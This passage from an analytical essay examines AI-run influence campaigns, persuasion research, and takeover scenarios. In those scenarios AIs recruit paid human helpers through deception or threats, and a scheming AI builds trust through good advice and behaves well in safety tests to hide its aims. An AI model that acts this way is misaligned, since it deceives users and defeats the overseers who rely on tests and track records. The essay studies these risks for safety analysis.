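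The larger a sponsor's share of all bought messages, the more it has to lose by making people suspicious of them. A sponsor behind 1% of these messages bears little of the harm from the distrust it creates, so it has little reason to hold back. An AI behind most of them would mainly be making its own future messages less effective. The argument that bought influence limits itself is therefore stronger for one dominant AI than for thousands of smaller sponsors that each use AI.

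Nobody has measured how much a large crowd of AI accounts would change real people's opinions. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated such a crowd on an artificial social network. It compared runs containing 10,000 simulated civilians with matching runs that added 1,000 AI operators, and repeated each comparison 13 times. On a scale from 0 to 10, one campaign raised support for eating insects by 0.132 points and trust in Russia by 0.130. Another lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336.

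These effects are small for a campaign with one operator for every ten civilians, but Olejnik and colleagues stress that their figures are not estimates of real-world persuasion. A language model judged how persuasive each post was, and a formula the researchers chose in advance converted that judgement into a change of opinion. None of the simulated campaign's ten phases involves the civilians discovering that the operators work together, so the results can't show whether exposure would limit such a campaign.

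### Sponsors who gain from distrust

Some sponsors may be pleased if exposing a campaign makes people suspicious of honest speakers too. Schroeder, Cha and their co-authors suggest that an exposed campaign can cause as much confusion as a successful one. People may also mistake real users for bots, or call them bots to discredit them.

Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter shows why it is hard to tell whether such campaigns work. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. But Schroeder and his co-authors point out that its aims also included spreading uncertainty and distrust.

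A sponsor can gain from general distrust even if people also trust the sponsor less. In the earlier example, where a sponsor invents local support for a factory, officials might stop reading comments from either side. Residents would then lose their main way of being heard, while the sponsor would still have its lobbyists. An AI could benefit in the same way if people might organise to resist its aims, but it would also be harmed if it needed the public to believe it.

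Schroeder, Cha and their co-authors expect many people who stop trusting crowds to fall back on follower counts, verification badges and fame, which would favour celebrities and large brands over ordinary people. They also see a more hopeful possibility that people will rely more on news outlets they can hold to account. A sponsor could respond by hiring people the public still trusts, as Steyer did with Carlos Eduardo Espina. But there are few such people, and they are expensive and have a lot to lose, so a sponsor is more limited in hiring them than in inventing a crowd.

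### Influence that doesn't need trust

Arguments can persuade people who have reason to doubt the source, as with the chatbots that sold sponsored books despite the labels. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Participants earned money for correct quiz answers while chatting with either a person who had a financial incentive to persuade them or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since superseded. They knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful. When the partner argued for the wrong one of two answers, participants chose that answer 46% of the time with the AI and 35% of the time with a person.

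Some participants would have got those questions wrong anyway, so the percentages overstate how many people the partners misled. The gap between the percentages is better evidence that the AI was more persuasive than the humans. However, the AI's influence faded during the ten-question quiz, while the human persuaders' influence did not. Participants may have been learning that the AI was unreliable. If so, the discount can develop within a single conversation. It would presumably develop more slowly where people can't easily check the answers, as in politics.

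Suspicion also matters little to officials who only want a justification for a decision they already favour, which may have been true of some in the clean-air vote. Other officials may believe the messages. Schroeder, Lutscher and their co-authors warn that journalists, election monitors and policymakers in African countries could mistake fake agreement online for national opinion. An estimated 36% of people in the region used the internet in 2025, but they include many of the journalists, politicians and teachers who influence what everyone else discusses. They could spread a fake consensus through radio programmes and private conversations, where listeners couldn't see the account histories or matching posts that might make them suspicious.

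### What writers on AI risk assume

In some accounts of how AI systems could take over, the AIs rely on human helpers. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagines AIs recruiting people through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later. The AIs give their recruits valuable inventions and instructions for making money, and the recruits rent servers and buy property where the AIs can operate safely. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* lists money, human labour and social influence among the means an AI might use to gain power, though it emphasises that monitoring and competition could stop the AI.

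Being paid makes people less credible, but this hardly matters for a helper who rents a server for an AI, because nobody has to believe her for the work to be useful. She could still reveal the scheme, but if ten such helpers each had a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that any of them would is only about 1%.

Others doubt that AI systems would need bought support or get much from it. In Forethought's scenario, loyal AI systems do most of what human supporters would otherwise do. Jones and Bergen take seriously the possibility that persuasive language models will make little difference, either because they don't improve on the best human messages or because opposing messages cancel out. They also give reasons to expect a larger effect, including the low cost of generated text and some evidence that repetition makes claims more believable.

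These views conflict less than they seem to, because an AI could fail to change public opinion and still get a few people to do a job. The argument that bought influence limits itself applies mainly to public opinion, so it offers little reassurance about scenarios like Karnofsky's.

### Trust earned through real service

An AI could also gain influence by being useful instead of buying it. Someone who has followed a chatbot's tax advice for three years with good results can rely on her own experience and doesn't need an endorsement. There is no hidden payment to expose, so the AI's influence can grow with time and scale. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* predicts that this kind of usefulness would be a central reason people deploy unsafe systems, because people find it harder to resist using a system that has proved its value.

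A good record is strong evidence of competence but much weaker evidence of good intentions. Suppose a well-intentioned, competent AI gives good advice 95% of the time and a careless one 70% of the time. After 20 good answers in a row, the likelihood ratio is about 450 in favor of the competent AI, so a user who started with even odds can be more than 99% sure she isn't dealing with the careless one. But an AI building up influence for its own aims would also have strong reason to give good advice 95% of the time. If it did, the likelihood ratio between it and the well-intentioned AI would be 1, so its record would reveal no more about its intentions than a paid endorser's praise reveals about a product when the endorser praises everything. The user would need other evidence of the AI's aims, and safety tests may not provide it, because an AI could behave well in them for the same reason.
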